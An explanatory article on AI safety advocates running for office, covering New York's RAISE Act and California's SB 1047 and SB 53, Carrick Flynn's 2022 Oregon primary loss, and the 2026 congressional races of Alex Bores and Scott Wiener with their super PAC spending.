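# Running for elected office to advance AI safety policy

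## What elected office allows an AI safety advocate to do

AI safety is work to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including human extinction. Some of that work is technical, and some concerns laws on what the companies that build the most capable systems must test, publish and report, and what they may not release. People who want such laws can advise officials, lobby, work for a legislator, or give money to organisations and candidates. They can also run for office, and in the United States a few have. Carrick Flynn, an AI policy researcher, lost a congressional primary in Oregon in 2022. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, lost one in Manhattan in June 2026. Scott Wiener, a California state senator, won a seat in Congress from San Francisco in November 2026.

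A candidate who loses has spent a year or more campaigning, so the case for running depends on what an officeholder can do that a good adviser cannot.

### The powers of a legislator

A legislator can introduce a bill and, as its sponsor, decide which amendments to accept and when to stop compromising. An adviser can write the entire bill but can only make suggestions about those decisions.

The sponsor also bargains for a floor vote. In New York, the Senate majority leader and the Assembly speaker decide which bills reach the floor, so a bill with majority support in both chambers can die without anyone voting against it. Members earn these leaders' goodwill over years and use it to get votes on a few bills they care about.

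Members can also ask for a line of spending in the budget. If the budget is large enough, even a small line is a lot of money for a small field. In Albany, the state capital, members make these requests through budget letters, and Bores led one that asked for a research centre on alternative proteins.

Committee members question witnesses in public, and the answers stay on the record. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked a Senate committee for regulation in May 2023. Two years later he told a different committee that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" (Gioino, 2026, *Give the American people a say in how AI develops*, Fortune).

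Elected office can also lead to more powerful positions. Members of the House sometimes become senators, governors or cabinet secretaries, and a cabinet secretary may have more influence over AI policy than any single member of Congress.

Office also brings attention, but this is a weaker advantage because outsiders can get it too. In 2026 Bores, Senator Scott Wiener and Daniel Didech, an Illinois state representative, issued a nonbinding call for AI companies to agree to pace the development of more powerful models until safety research catches up, with independent verification. The announcement from Wiener's office, *Bores, Didech and Wiener propose independently verified agreement*, described them as the lawmakers behind the country's three strongest state laws on frontier AI.

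### The RAISE Act

The best example is New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Bores sponsored in the Assembly and Andrew Gounardes sponsored in the state Senate.

Bores represents part of the East Side of Manhattan and used to be an engineer at the data company Palantir. He took up AI safety after Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. That safety bill, by Wiener, had passed the legislature by wide margins despite opposition from companies such as Google and OpenAI. MIT Technology Review saw an early draft of the RAISE Act and reported that Bores wanted to revive some of SB 1047's ideas while answering the objections that had led to its defeat. In an interview with City & State (2025), a magazine on New York politics, he compared AI to uranium, which can power homes or make a bomb and so calls for basic safety standards. Explaining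 his urgency to Tech Brew (2025), he cited a warning, in a report Newsom had commissioned after the veto, that governments had limited time to shape AI policy. Bores said legislators were trying to add rules for social media ten to twenty years late.

Both chambers passed the bill in June 2025, despite what City & State (2025) called intense last-minute lobbying by technology companies. A second proposal, the New York AI Act, on transparency and discrimination, passed the Senate that month but died in the Assembly, where Bores sat. His supporters say he got his own bill to the floor by using up much of the leadership's goodwill toward him. The outcome is consistent with that, but some of these supporters were also raising money for him, and he had plenty of help. Gounardes had twelve co-sponsors in the Senate, two of them Republicans, and Gioino reports that a coalition of 55 organisations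 backed the bill. Bores also defended it under questioning on the Assembly floor for about ninety minutes and evidently knew the subject well, but members have usually decided how to vote before such a debate begins.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as passed, applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train "frontier" models. These are models whose training takes more than 10²⁶ computational operations and costs over $100 million, along with some cheaper models derived from them. Each developer had to write a safety protocol, publish it with limited redactions, keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. It could not release a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious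 injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, through a weapon of mass destruction or through crimes the model committed with no meaningful human involvement.

Governor Kathy Hochul still had to sign the bill. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, she used nearly all the time available to her, and the bill would have died if she had not acted by the end of the year. A New York governor can also sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will then pass changes to it, known as a chapter amendment. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the governor negotiates these changes with the legislative leaders and the bill's sponsor. The sponsor therefore takes part in the last and most important round of drafting, where an outside adviser has no place.

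The legislators were in a weak position, however, because overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber. The law firm Cozen O'Connor, in *New York Note* (2025), judged an override unlikely because the Senate majority no longer had a supermajority. In December Hochul replaced the whole bill with text almost identical to SB 53, the milder law Wiener had passed in California that autumn, as Axios reported in *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). In her signing memorandum, quoted in DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained of "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes a stalemate, after which the legislators won back some of their provisions. Hochul signed the Act on 19 December 2025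 and the amendments on 27 March 2026. The replacement, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the earlier article and enacts a new one.

| | Passed in June 2025 | In force from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the main duties | Developers with over $100 million in training compute costs | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
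| Threshold of harm | 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion |
| Release of a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | No ban; the developer must publish and follow its own safety framework |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, or 24 if life is in imminent danger |
| Theft of a model's weights | Reportable if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | Reportable if it results in death or injury |
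| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Rulemaking | None | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

The ban on release was the largest loss. The revenue test matters too, because a company can raise billions from investors and train a very capable model while selling almost nothing. The sponsors presented the 72-hour reporting deadline as a win, since California allows 15 days, but the list of incidents that companies must report became much shorter. The June text would have required a company to report a theft of weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) as a warning sign, whereas the final law generally lets it wait until somebody is hurt.

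Other changes made the law stricter. The final version has a lower casualty threshold, and it covers disasters of that size that occur when a model evades its developer's or user's control, even if no weapon or crime is involved. It also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. MultiState notes that the final Act lacks the outside audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts, but the governor did not remove them, since the text that the legislature passed in June already lacked both.

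The reaction of Tech:NYC, an industry group, is one measure of how much the bill changed. In June Tech:NYC (2025) warned that the RAISE Act and other bills would "squander our state's position as a leader in AI". In December Tech:NYC (2025) called the bill's alignment with California a positive step. Bores still considered the result a victory because, in his view, it had shown that SB 53 was "not the ceiling".

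He has a point, though a narrow one. The big developers already had to comply with California's law, so New York's law matters for what it adds. The main additions, according to the law firm Davis Polk, are the shorter deadline, disclosure statements that large developers must file before they operate in the state, and a regulator with power to write further rules. The regulator could matter most. The new office opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and a week later the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

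A legislator can also try again for provisions he lost in an earlier bill. At the end of October 2026, Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a second bill (StateScoop, *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight*, 2026). It would cover companies that have spent over $1 billion on frontier models in three years, whatever their revenue. State-licensed examiners would check the companies' safety claims, and the state could limit the computing power developers use for training when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk.

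### SB 1047 and SB 53

Senator Scott Wiener's record in California is similar. SB 1047 aimed to stop the use of AI for attacks on infrastructure, weapons of mass destruction and automated crime, and would have set up a public computing cluster for researchers and startups. When Governor Newsom vetoed it, Wiener's office called the decision a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations, in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. A year later Wiener returned with SB 53, which relies on published safety frameworks and incident reports, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. In both states the legislature was willing to go further than the governor, and the sponsor ended up with a law about transparency. Hochul also took her replacement text from the California law, which Wiener could hardly have planned.

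### From a statehouse to Congress

The federal government may override state law. About a week before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump issued an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, and DWT names the New York and California laws as prime targets. This risk gives a state legislator who has passed a safety law a reason to seek a seat in Congress.

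Passing a bill is much harder in Congress than in the New York legislature. New York's 213 legislators passed 856 bills in the 2025 session, about four per member. The 535 members of Congress introduced roughly 16,000 bills in 2023 and 2024, and 274 became law, which is under 2 percent, or about one law for every two members over two years. A first-term House member is one of 435, chairs no committee and has no seniority, so a newcomer will probably not beat that rate and may well do worse. The count does understate a member's influence, because much of what Congress enacts is included in large bills sponsored by someone else.

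A newcomer with a reputation might do better than the average newcomer. Eric Neyman, who writes about political donations, argued in *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* (2026) that House Democrats would treat Bores as their expert on AI, and that he would have substantial influence on the party's priorities even in his first term. Neyman was urging readers to donate at the time. Bores lost, so the prediction was never tested, but Wiener's first term will be a better test of whether a reputation helps a newcomer.

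The state records are limited as evidence for a different reason, which is that Wiener and Bores are unusually productive politicians. Wiener had passed more than a hundred state laws when he announced his run, according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*, and supporters of Bores say he passed more bills in his first year than any other first-year member. The RAISE Act and SB 53 show what an able legislator can do with a seat, but they are very weak evidence of what the typical winner of a House race would achieve.

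### Two kinds of candidate

Flynn was an AI safety specialist who entered politics, while Bores and Wiener were working politicians who took up AI safety. Bores has a degree in computer science, but he was already in the Assembly when he wrote his bill. This difference matters to anyone considering a run or a donation. A specialist's commitment to the cause is hardly in doubt, but nobody knows whether they can win votes, trade favours or get a bill past a hostile governor. A working politician has already demonstrated political skills but may not keep AI safety a high priority once other demands come in.

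All the evidence from Albany and Sacramento concerns working politicians, so it does not automatically apply to a specialist who runs for office. If anything, it supports a less demanding plan for the specialist: finding and helping a legislator like Gounardes.

### Primaries, safe seats and money

A primary picks a party's candidate. In a safe seat, where one party's voters dominate, the primary in effect decides who holds the office. Bores and Wiener both ran for safe Democratic seats. California, unlike New York, puts all candidates in a single open primary, and the top two meet in November even if they belong to the same party.

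In the 2026 elections, a donor could give a candidate for Congress at most $3,500 for the primary and another $3,500 for the general election. Super PACs are committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate that spending with a candidate. Two networks of super PACs now oppose each other on AI policy. AI investors and executives fund Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and a single set of national rules. Public First, which gets much of its money from Anthropic, supports candidates who favour safeguards.

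This spending may also influence people who already hold office. In the spring of 2026 Neyman wrote that, according to his contacts in Washington, members of Congress were being advised to avoid pro-safety positions in case Leading the Future targeted them. His account is second-hand, but if it is right, a legislator elected on AI safety will also have to find colleagues willing to risk their own seats by supporting it.

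## Carrick Flynn's 2022 campaign in Oregon

Carrick Flynn worked in AI governance before entering politics, but he ran for Congress mainly on preventing pandemics. He grew up poor in Vernonia, an Oregon timber town, where a flood destroyed his family's home. He went to the University of Oregon on a scholarship and then to Yale Law School, and spent about five years abroad doing legal and human rights work. He later worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to human survival. In a candidate survey for Ballotpedia's *Carrick Flynn*, he said he had co-founded the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford before joining the research faculty at Georgetown University. He moved back to Oregon in 2020.

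Flynn had studied pandemics since 2015. *What does a crypto tycoon want with Oregon’s new congressional district?* (VanderHart, 2022) reported that he helped write a policy that became part of a White House plan for pandemic prevention. Congress then left the plan out of the 2021 infrastructure bill, which Flynn called "insanity" and gave as a key reason for running. Focusing on pandemics also made political sense, since voters had just lived through COVID-19 and ChatGPT was still ten months away. His Ballotpedia platform had seven headings, none about AI. On his own website, even pandemic prevention came below jobs, health care and bipartisanship.

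### The race and the money

Oregon gained a sixth congressional district after the 2020 census. It runs from Portland's southwestern suburbs past Salem and leans Democratic. The new seat had no incumbent, and nine Democrats entered the primary. The strongest was Andrea Salinas, a state representative and former aide to the Senate leader Harry Reid.

Flynn launched his campaign on 1 February 2022. Much of his early support came from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and estimates to decide how to do the most good and that included many early AI safety donors. That month, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Flynn's former boss at Oxford, who made biosecurity grants at the foundation Open Philanthropy, asked the movement's members online to donate. He estimated that raising $1 million would spare Flynn at least 250 hours of fundraising, and that having those hours free would increase his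 chance of winning by more than two percentage points. By these estimates, donating made sense for people who thought Flynn's election would do more good than $50 million in donations.

The campaign met that target, raising $1,147,786 according to ProPublica's *Carrick Flynn For Oregon* (2022). VanderHart reported in April that most of the money so far had come from outside the state. It is less clear that Flynn spent the time saved with voters. In early May, he estimated in Willamette Week's *Carrick Flynn Says He’s No Instrument of Crypto Cash* (2022) that he had knocked on fewer than 500 doors.

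A super PAC called Protect Our Future soon spent far more than the campaign. Its main donor was Sam Bankman-Fried, a 30-year-old effective altruist who had founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. He supplied $23 million of the $28 million it had raised by the end of June, according to *Protect Our Future PAC* (2022), a profile by the Annenberg Public Policy Center. The group advertised heavily on television, on radio and by mail, presenting Flynn as a creator of jobs and a friend to seniors.

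On 11 April news broke that House Majority PAC, a group close to Speaker Nancy Pelosi that rarely takes sides in primaries, was also buying ads for Flynn. Six of his eight rivals jointly protested, and Senator Jeff Merkley of Oregon called the decision "flat-out wrong". The PAC said that supporting Flynn was a step towards keeping the House Democratic. His rivals suspected that it wanted Bankman-Fried's money. Later filings showed that Bankman-Fried had given it $6 million, which is consistent with a bargain but doesn't prove there was one.

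A third group, Justice Unites Us, said it existed to support Asian American and Pacific Islander voters, though its only spending at the time was for Flynn, who is white. It did not have to name its donor until three days after the vote. Its first filing listed a health care group as the donor, but that group knew nothing about the donation. After reporters asked, Justice Unites Us blamed a "typo" and named Protect Our Future, according to Willamette Week's *Three Political Action Committees Supporting Democratic Candidate Carrick Flynn Are All Backed* (2022).

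In the last week of the race, Protect Our Future began attacking Salinas. ProPublica's *Protect Our Future Pac Independent Expenditures* (2022) lists $935,705 in spending against her between 11 and 14 May. She was the only Democrat the group attacked in any race. One ad called her a drug company lobbyist. A reader who traced the ad's citations found that the source for this claim described her as a lobbyist for public employee unions. A pharmacy benefits company was one of her eleven lobbying clients in 2014 and gave her $250 in 2018.

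Salinas won on 17 May with 26,101 votes, or 36.8 percent. Flynn came second with 13,052, or 18.4 percent. Outside groups had spent about $13.2 million to elect him, which comes to $1,009 for each vote he received.

| Spending on Flynn's side | Amount | Per Flynn vote |
|---|---|---|
| Protect Our Future, for Flynn | $10,452,690 | $801 |
| Protect Our Future, against Salinas | $935,705 | $72 |
| House Majority PAC | about $939,000 | $72 |
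| Justice Unites Us | about $846,000 | $65 |
| All outside groups | about $13.2 million | $1,009 |
| Flynn's own campaign | $1,147,786 | $88 |

### Why Flynn lost

The day after the vote, an effective altruist who had given Flynn the maximum donation published a post-mortem. The donor attributed the loss to Flynn's lack of local connections, his recent return to the state, his inexperience at talking like a politician, the hostile press that followed, and a rival super PAC. The donor thought that a future candidate could avoid most of these problems by preparing years ahead, and that Flynn would probably have won if he had first held local office. A Democratic organiser from the district, whose group had hosted a forum with Flynn, replied that his supporters had little idea how the campaign had looked locally.

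The two agreed that Flynn's local ties were weak, and the evidence for this is good. He had been registered to vote in Oregon since he was 18 but had voted in only two of the past 30 elections. His campaign pointed out that he had spent many years abroad. The organiser counted fewer than ten contributions to Flynn from Oregonians outside his family, compared with more than 750 for Salinas. The governor, the state's largest newspaper, Planned Parenthood and a major union also supported her.

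But a local record was not enough to win. Teresa Alonso Leon, another sitting state representative, got 6.5 percent, and Loretta Smith, a former county commissioner, got 10 percent. Flynn beat both, presumably because voters had seen his ads, but the ads were not nearly enough to win him the race.

His message was also unclear. The organiser recalled voters asking what it meant that he had "directed a billion dollars to health programs", and whom he had worked with. Even the sympathetic host of *Podcast interview with Carrick Flynn* admitted after the race to having known little more during the campaign than that Flynn was "against pandemics". This was partly because Protect Our Future, which could not legally coordinate with Flynn, paid for most of what voters saw of him.

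Flynn did some of the damage himself when he seemed, on a podcast, to play down protections for the spotted owl and to sympathise with Timber Unity, a group that Oregon environmentalists regard as extremist. His spokesman said Flynn had misspoken. Flynn told Willamette Week that he was "emphatically not" a supporter of the group and had been talking about the economic harm to towns like his own.

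Many people also disliked the source of the money. One constituent called Flynn "Mr. Creepy Funds", and another thought he was a Russian bot, according to MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism, where the far future counts a lot more* (2022). Cody Reynolds, a rival who had put $2.7 million into his own campaign, told NPR that democracy was dead if Flynn won (Michigan Public's *Bitter feuds and crypto ties* (2022)). Another rival filed a complaint alleging that Flynn's campaign had illegally coordinated with the super PAC, which both denied. Flynn said he had never been in contact with Sam Bankman-Fried, though he had known Bankman-Fried's brother Gabe, who ran a pandemic prevention group, since at least 2019.

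Resentment of a crypto donor cannot fully explain Flynn's loss, because Protect Our Future also backed Lucy McBath in Georgia, Robert Garcia in California and Valerie Foushee in North Carolina, and all three won their primaries. According to the post-mortem, opponents tried the same attack on other candidates Bankman-Fried supported, mostly without success, and political experience made the difference. That explanation seems right to me but incomplete, and the comparison between the candidates is imperfect.

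The group spent at least five times as much on Flynn as on any other candidate it backed, and it may have picked the others because they were already likely to win. A person who grew up in the district offered a better explanation: Flynn had a thin record and had not made clear to voters who he was, so they came to know him by his rich donor's crypto money.

The remaining explanation is spending by BOLD PAC, the campaign arm of the Congressional Hispanic Caucus, which announced $1 million of advertising for Salinas on 25 April (BOLD PAC 2022). Some of Flynn's sympathisers saw this as bad luck, since he happened to be running against a promising Hispanic legislator in a year with few other openings for one. A critic replied that Flynn's own backers had provoked the spending, because BOLD PAC had bought no ads in the race until ten days after House Majority PAC stepped in. Both were partly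 right, since BOLD PAC wrote that December that it had recruited Salinas in the first place and had "doubled down" when outside money poured in for her opponent (BOLD PAC 2022).

The ads supporting Salinas probably turned a close race into a large win, but it is harder to believe that Flynn would have won without them. Salinas told NPR in May that she had been on air for about three weeks and Flynn for about twelve. A poll early that month had her ahead by only 18 percent to 14, with most voters uncommitted. She then doubled her share while Flynn gained about four points, which suggests that the first million dollars spent on her side had far more effect than the eleventh million spent on his. But she won by 13,049 votes, so to change the result, the ads would have had to take about 6,500 votes from Flynn or win her about 13,000 from everyone else.

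### The costs and the defence

The organiser complained mainly about the harm to Salinas. Her supporters had to give heavily to answer a large number of ads, some of them untrue, and then had to raise money again for a close general election. Flynn conceded on election night and offered to knock on doors for her, Monahan reported in *Crypto-Backed Oregon Congressional Candidate Loses to Andrea Salinas Despite $13 Million*. In November Salinas beat the Republican, Mike Erickson, by 50.1 percent to 47.7, a margin of 7,210 votes. House Majority PAC, which had tried to defeat her in the spring, spent more than $2 million against Erickson in the final weeks, according to the filings in ProPublica's *Oregon’s 6th District House Race* (2022). Democrats won the seat despite the primary fight, but the general election was close enough that the fight had been a real risk.

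That margin also undermines the case for Flynn. The Hill's *Mystery PAC backed by crypto billionaire wants to stop next COVID* had described every seat where Protect Our Future was spending as safe for Democrats, and some of Flynn's supporters reportedly took the general election for granted. alexrichard, a contributor to an effective altruist forum, argued after the vote that Flynn would probably have lost, given how narrowly Salinas won. Nobody can know, since he too would have had the party's money. But Flynn had weaker local ties than Salinas, and he would have lost if he had done only slightly worse than she did.

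FTX, the company run by Flynn's main backer, Bankman-Fried, collapsed in the week of the general election and filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later. If Flynn had won, he would have entered Congress after a disgraced financier had spent over $11 million to elect him. He would also have been a junior member of the minority party, because Republicans took the House. *EA Shouldn't Try to Exercise Direct Political Power* had warned in July that this was likely and would leave him with almost no influence for two years.

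In May the post-mortem described it as good news that the bad press focused on Flynn and Bankman-Fried and hardly touched effective altruism. But by October MIT Technology Review was citing the campaign in a critical article about the movement, and in November Bankman-Fried, the movement's most famous donor, was ruined. His fraud surely did much more damage than the Oregon race, but the race had already made it easy to see the connection between the movement, his money and political power.

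The main defence of the campaign was that its lessons justified running it. The post-mortem's author thought that an unknown who came second out of nine, despite avoidable mistakes, had shown that effective altruists could compete for open seats. The author guessed that more than 30 percent of American effective altruists would have a decent chance of reaching Congress, say 20 percent or better, if they devoted themselves to a local community and practised speaking to voters. One race is too little evidence for that estimate, especially when the candidate had $13 million of outside help. Any county party chair could also have taught several of the lessons for free, such as voting in every election and holding local office first.

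### How much one race can show

Before the primary, Flynn's supporters mostly put his chance of winning at between 20 and 50 percent. A sceptic who followed elections closely put it at about 5 percent and expected him to get around 10 percent of the vote. The loss is only weak evidence for the sceptic's estimate, because a loss was 95 percent likely under that estimate and 60 percent likely if Flynn had a 40 percent chance of winning, a ratio of about 1.6. The vote share is more informative but gives mixed evidence, since Flynn did almost twice as well as the sceptic expected but got only half as many votes as the winner.

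We can't tell from the race how much each of Flynn's handicaps hurt him, because he had all of them at once. His loss does rule out the idea that enough advertising will elect anyone. *Early spending research and Carrick Flynn* summarises findings that the candidate who raises the most money in a contested primary usually wins, along with the objection that fundraising may reflect support that already exists. Flynn's case fits the objection, since most of the money came from one man in the Bahamas and didn't reflect support in Oregon.

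The largest gap in the campaign's evidence on AI safety is that Flynn did not ask for votes on the issue. His opponents attacked his donor, his voting record and his remarks about owls, but not his work on AI. His defeat is therefore no evidence of how voters would treat a candidate who campaigned on AI safety.

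## The 2026 campaigns of Alex Bores and Scott Wiener

Alex Bores and Scott Wiener announced runs for Congress in the same week of October 2025. Each had sponsored his state's main AI safety law, and each ran for a safe Democratic seat whose incumbent had been in Congress for more than thirty years. Unlike Flynn, they had records on AI that opponents could attack, but opponents spent heavily only against Bores.

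### Leading the Future's first target

Jerry Nadler, first elected in 1992, was retiring from New York's 12th district. The district covers upper and midtown Manhattan and is one of the richest and most Democratic in the country. Eight Democrats ran in the primary, according to Ballotpedia. They included Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, and George Conway, a former Republican lawyer known for attacking President Trump. Another candidate, Micah Lasher, was a state Assembly member like Bores and had worked for both Nadler and former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Bores had been in the Assembly for less than three years.

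In November, Leading the Future named Bores as the first candidate it would try to defeat, citing his work on the RAISE Act. It promised to also target others who "play political games with the future of American leadership". When it launched that summer, the network had promised to oppose candidates whose AI policies would "stifle innovation", help China overtake the United States or delay AI's benefits, according to Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*. It told Newsday that it supported regulation as long as Congress took the lead. It had opposed the original RAISE Act but accepted the amended one.

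Later the network argued that Anthropic was buying the seat. Its spokesperson said that "Anthropic and its allies" had started the spending war (The New Republic, *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*). The dates contradict this, because Leading the Future had already spent $1.1 million attacking Bores by 19 February 2026, when Public First was just entering the race with $450,000 (Bloomberg, *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race*, 2026). Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, made a better version of the argument when he told Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, that the industry probably would not have created Leading the Future if Anthropic had not been promoting state AI laws.

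The attack ads were mostly about Bores's old job at Palantir. In January, City & State (2026) reported that Think Big, the network's Democratic arm, had spent $326,000 on one of them. Bores sent a cease-and-desist letter alleging that the ad contained false statements, and Think Big refused to back down. Bores said he had left Palantir because of its work on immigration enforcement. The subject made sense in a Democratic primary, where few voters would reject a candidate for regulating AI, but it was odd for a network whose donors included Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir.

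Bores responded by making AI, and the attack itself, a main theme of his campaign. A week before the vote, Bores (2026) argued in *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign* that other politicians would learn from the result "whether AI can be checked at all". He had not planned this, and said in his concession speech that he "didn't get in this race to make a point about AI", according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*.

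Lasher won the primary on 23 June. In early counts he had about 39 percent to Bores's 35, with Schlossberg a distant third. Lasher won the seat in November.

### Who paid for the ads

Press reports put outside spending on Bores's side at between $11 million and over $19 million, partly because reporters counted different committees on different dates. Federal filings support a figure of about $19 million for four committees. The totals for the two largest AI committees are as of 1 December and come from Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) and *Think Big* (2026), its page on Leading the Future's Democratic arm.

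| Committee | Position | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy PAC (Public First) | For Bores | $15.03 million |
| You Can Push Back | For Bores | about $2 million |
| Dream NYC | For Bores | at least $1.67 million |
| Guardrails Alliance | For Bores | at least $285,000 |
| Think Big (Leading the Future) | Against Bores | $8.16 million |

The Dream NYC figure covers only the period up to 10 June, and the Guardrails Alliance figure is the sum of two purchases listed in Citation Needed's *Tech Influence Watch*. The largest figure may be slightly too high. Jobs and Democracy PAC's treasurer told the Federal Election Commission, in the PAC's *Response to Request for Additional Information*, that the filing software had kept a refunded ad purchase in one report's total.

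Outside groups spent about $19 million to elect Bores and about $18 million to elect Lasher or stop Bores. The $18 million includes about $10 million that, according to NOTUS, a super PAC backed by Bloomberg spent supporting Lasher. Without that $10 million, Bores had more than twice as much outside money behind him as against him.

Much of the money for Bores also came late. By 9 June the Public First committee had spent only $3.90 million, according to Jobs and Democracy PAC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), which left about $11 million for the last two weeks. Think Big had spent $6.47 million by the same date, most of its eventual total, according to its own *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026). Early voting began on 13 June. In the final two weeks the Public First committee bought television time, newspaper ads and a billboard truck for $3,330.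 The $11 million would probably have done more for Bores in March, when fewer voters had made up their minds.

Most of the Public First committee's money came from Public First Action, a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. Citation Needed's *Networks* describes Anthropic as the network's chief funder. Brad Carson, the former Democratic congressman who helps run Public First, told Newsday that it had raised $30 million from nongovernmental organisations before Anthropic gave $20 million. Outsiders can't check his account without the donors' names. You Can Push Back was the project of Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who had invested in Anthropic.

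By early June, Anthropic employees had given $186,000 to Bores's own campaign. OpenAI employees had given it $57,500, although OpenAI's president was one of Leading the Future's biggest donors.

### What cost Bores the race

Lasher had the sort of support that usually wins an open seat. Nadler endorsed him on 9 February, and Governor Hochul, Bloomberg and many of the district's influential Democratic clubs also backed him (Nichols, 2026, *How a New York Primary Wound Up at the Center*). According to Rogelberg, Lasher was expected to win.

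His donors were local too. City & State (2026) reported in February that, of the four campaigns it compared, his got the largest share of its donations from the district, from Manhattan and from the state. Lasher's campaign manager joked that "we're gonna get crushed in those Berkeley election districts". But the comparison understates Bores's local support. He had raised more than $260,000 inside the district, about as much as his main rivals, and his local share was smaller because he had also raised a lot nationally. Flynn, by contrast, had hardly any local donors.

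The race also involved issues other than AI. Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community* (2026) described the candidates' views on Israel as a key focus and called the congressional district the most heavily Jewish in the country.

The attack ads could still have decided the result, because with a gap of about four points they needed to move only two voters in a hundred from Bores to Lasher. But there is no good evidence that they did. In March both networks gave Transformer their own polls, which disagreed about who was ahead, and each claimed that its ads were working (*Transformer's Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*).

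The ads also brought Bores attention and allies. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, said in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of a seat. Calvin has an interest in crediting the backlash, and a little-known legislator in a crowded race would normally start low and gain support as voters learned his name. But Leading the Future did provoke a backlash. Larsen said he had joined the race directly because of the threats against candidates like Bores, and Carson's group had formed to counter Leading the Future.

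Leading the Future's attacks probably won Bores more votes than they lost him. If the group had ignored him, he would have avoided $8 million of attacks but would probably have gone without most of the $19 million spent to help him, along with the national press coverage. He would have been a second-term legislator running against the incumbent's chosen successor and, by his own account, would not have campaigned on AI.

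Some voters may have disliked AI money whichever side it came from. Schlossberg told Bores in a debate that he was "in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic". On election night Lasher, who had benefited from $10 million of Bloomberg's support, said he would not take his cues from either company, which shows that he thought the complaint was popular. These remarks don't show how many votes the complaint changed. Flynn's rivals had made a similar complaint about his crypto money, but Bores, unlike Flynn, could answer by pointing to a law he had passed.

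Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, so the result was not a defeat for AI safety legislation. He also supported a moratorium on building data centres, which Bores did not. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser who was about to take a senior job at OpenAI, wrote after the vote that it wasn't "crazy" to argue that Leading the Future should have backed Bores.

Before the vote, Carson told Newsday that Lasher was very good on AI issues and said, "We win either way." If he was right, Public First spent $15 million on a choice between two supporters of the same law. The choice still mattered, because Bores would have brought technical knowledge and a stronger commitment to the issue. But donors who thought the alternative to Bores was an opponent of regulation overestimated what their money could achieve.

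### Wiener's win in San Francisco

Wiener won on 3 November against a rival endorsed by Nancy Pelosi, the retiring incumbent and former Speaker of the House. The incumbent's endorsement did not decide the race in San Francisco, though Wiener's rival had less backing than Lasher had in Manhattan, counting Bloomberg's millions.

Wiener had held elected office in the city for about fifteen years, first as a city supervisor and then as a state senator. Many voters knew him for his long effort to get more housing built, which included a 2025 law that allows taller apartment buildings near public transport. He had also worked for years on transit, health care, and gay and transgender rights. A voter could have supported or opposed him without having heard of SB 1047 or SB 53.

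The AI spending fight was also not repeated in Wiener's race. Transformer's tracker lists no spending by Think Big or Jobs and Democracy PAC for or against him. This may seem surprising, since Wiener wrote the bill that drew AI companies into politics. Lessons from the Bores race can't be the only reason Leading the Future stayed out, because it had already left Wiener alone before California's primary on 2 June, three weeks before Bores lost. It may have judged that Wiener was too well known for attack ads to work.

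Wiener's victory shows that a candidate with a record of regulating AI companies can win, even in the city where many of their employees live. It is only weak evidence that the record won him votes. In a survey of more than 6,000 people that Rogelberg cites, AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue but still ranked 29th of 39.

### Did the attack frighten other politicians?

Defeating Bores was only part of Leading the Future's aim. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that both networks were partly sending signals to other politicians. Leading the Future warned that it would target anyone who regulated AI without the industry's input, and Public First promised to help those it targeted.

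The threat seems to have had some effect at first. The warnings to members of Congress that Neyman heard about date from the spring, when Leading the Future had plenty of money and had not yet lost a fight. Bores similarly warned about the threat's effect on legislators elsewhere, though his warning also helped him raise money.

After the primary, the two sides gave different accounts. Calvin told Politico that Leading the Future had entered the race as "a genuinely frightening force" but that politicians did not seem to fear it much by the end. Carson called the loss a tactical defeat but a strategic victory, because it had shown how much money AI safety supporters could raise. Kovacevich thought they were making excuses for their failure.

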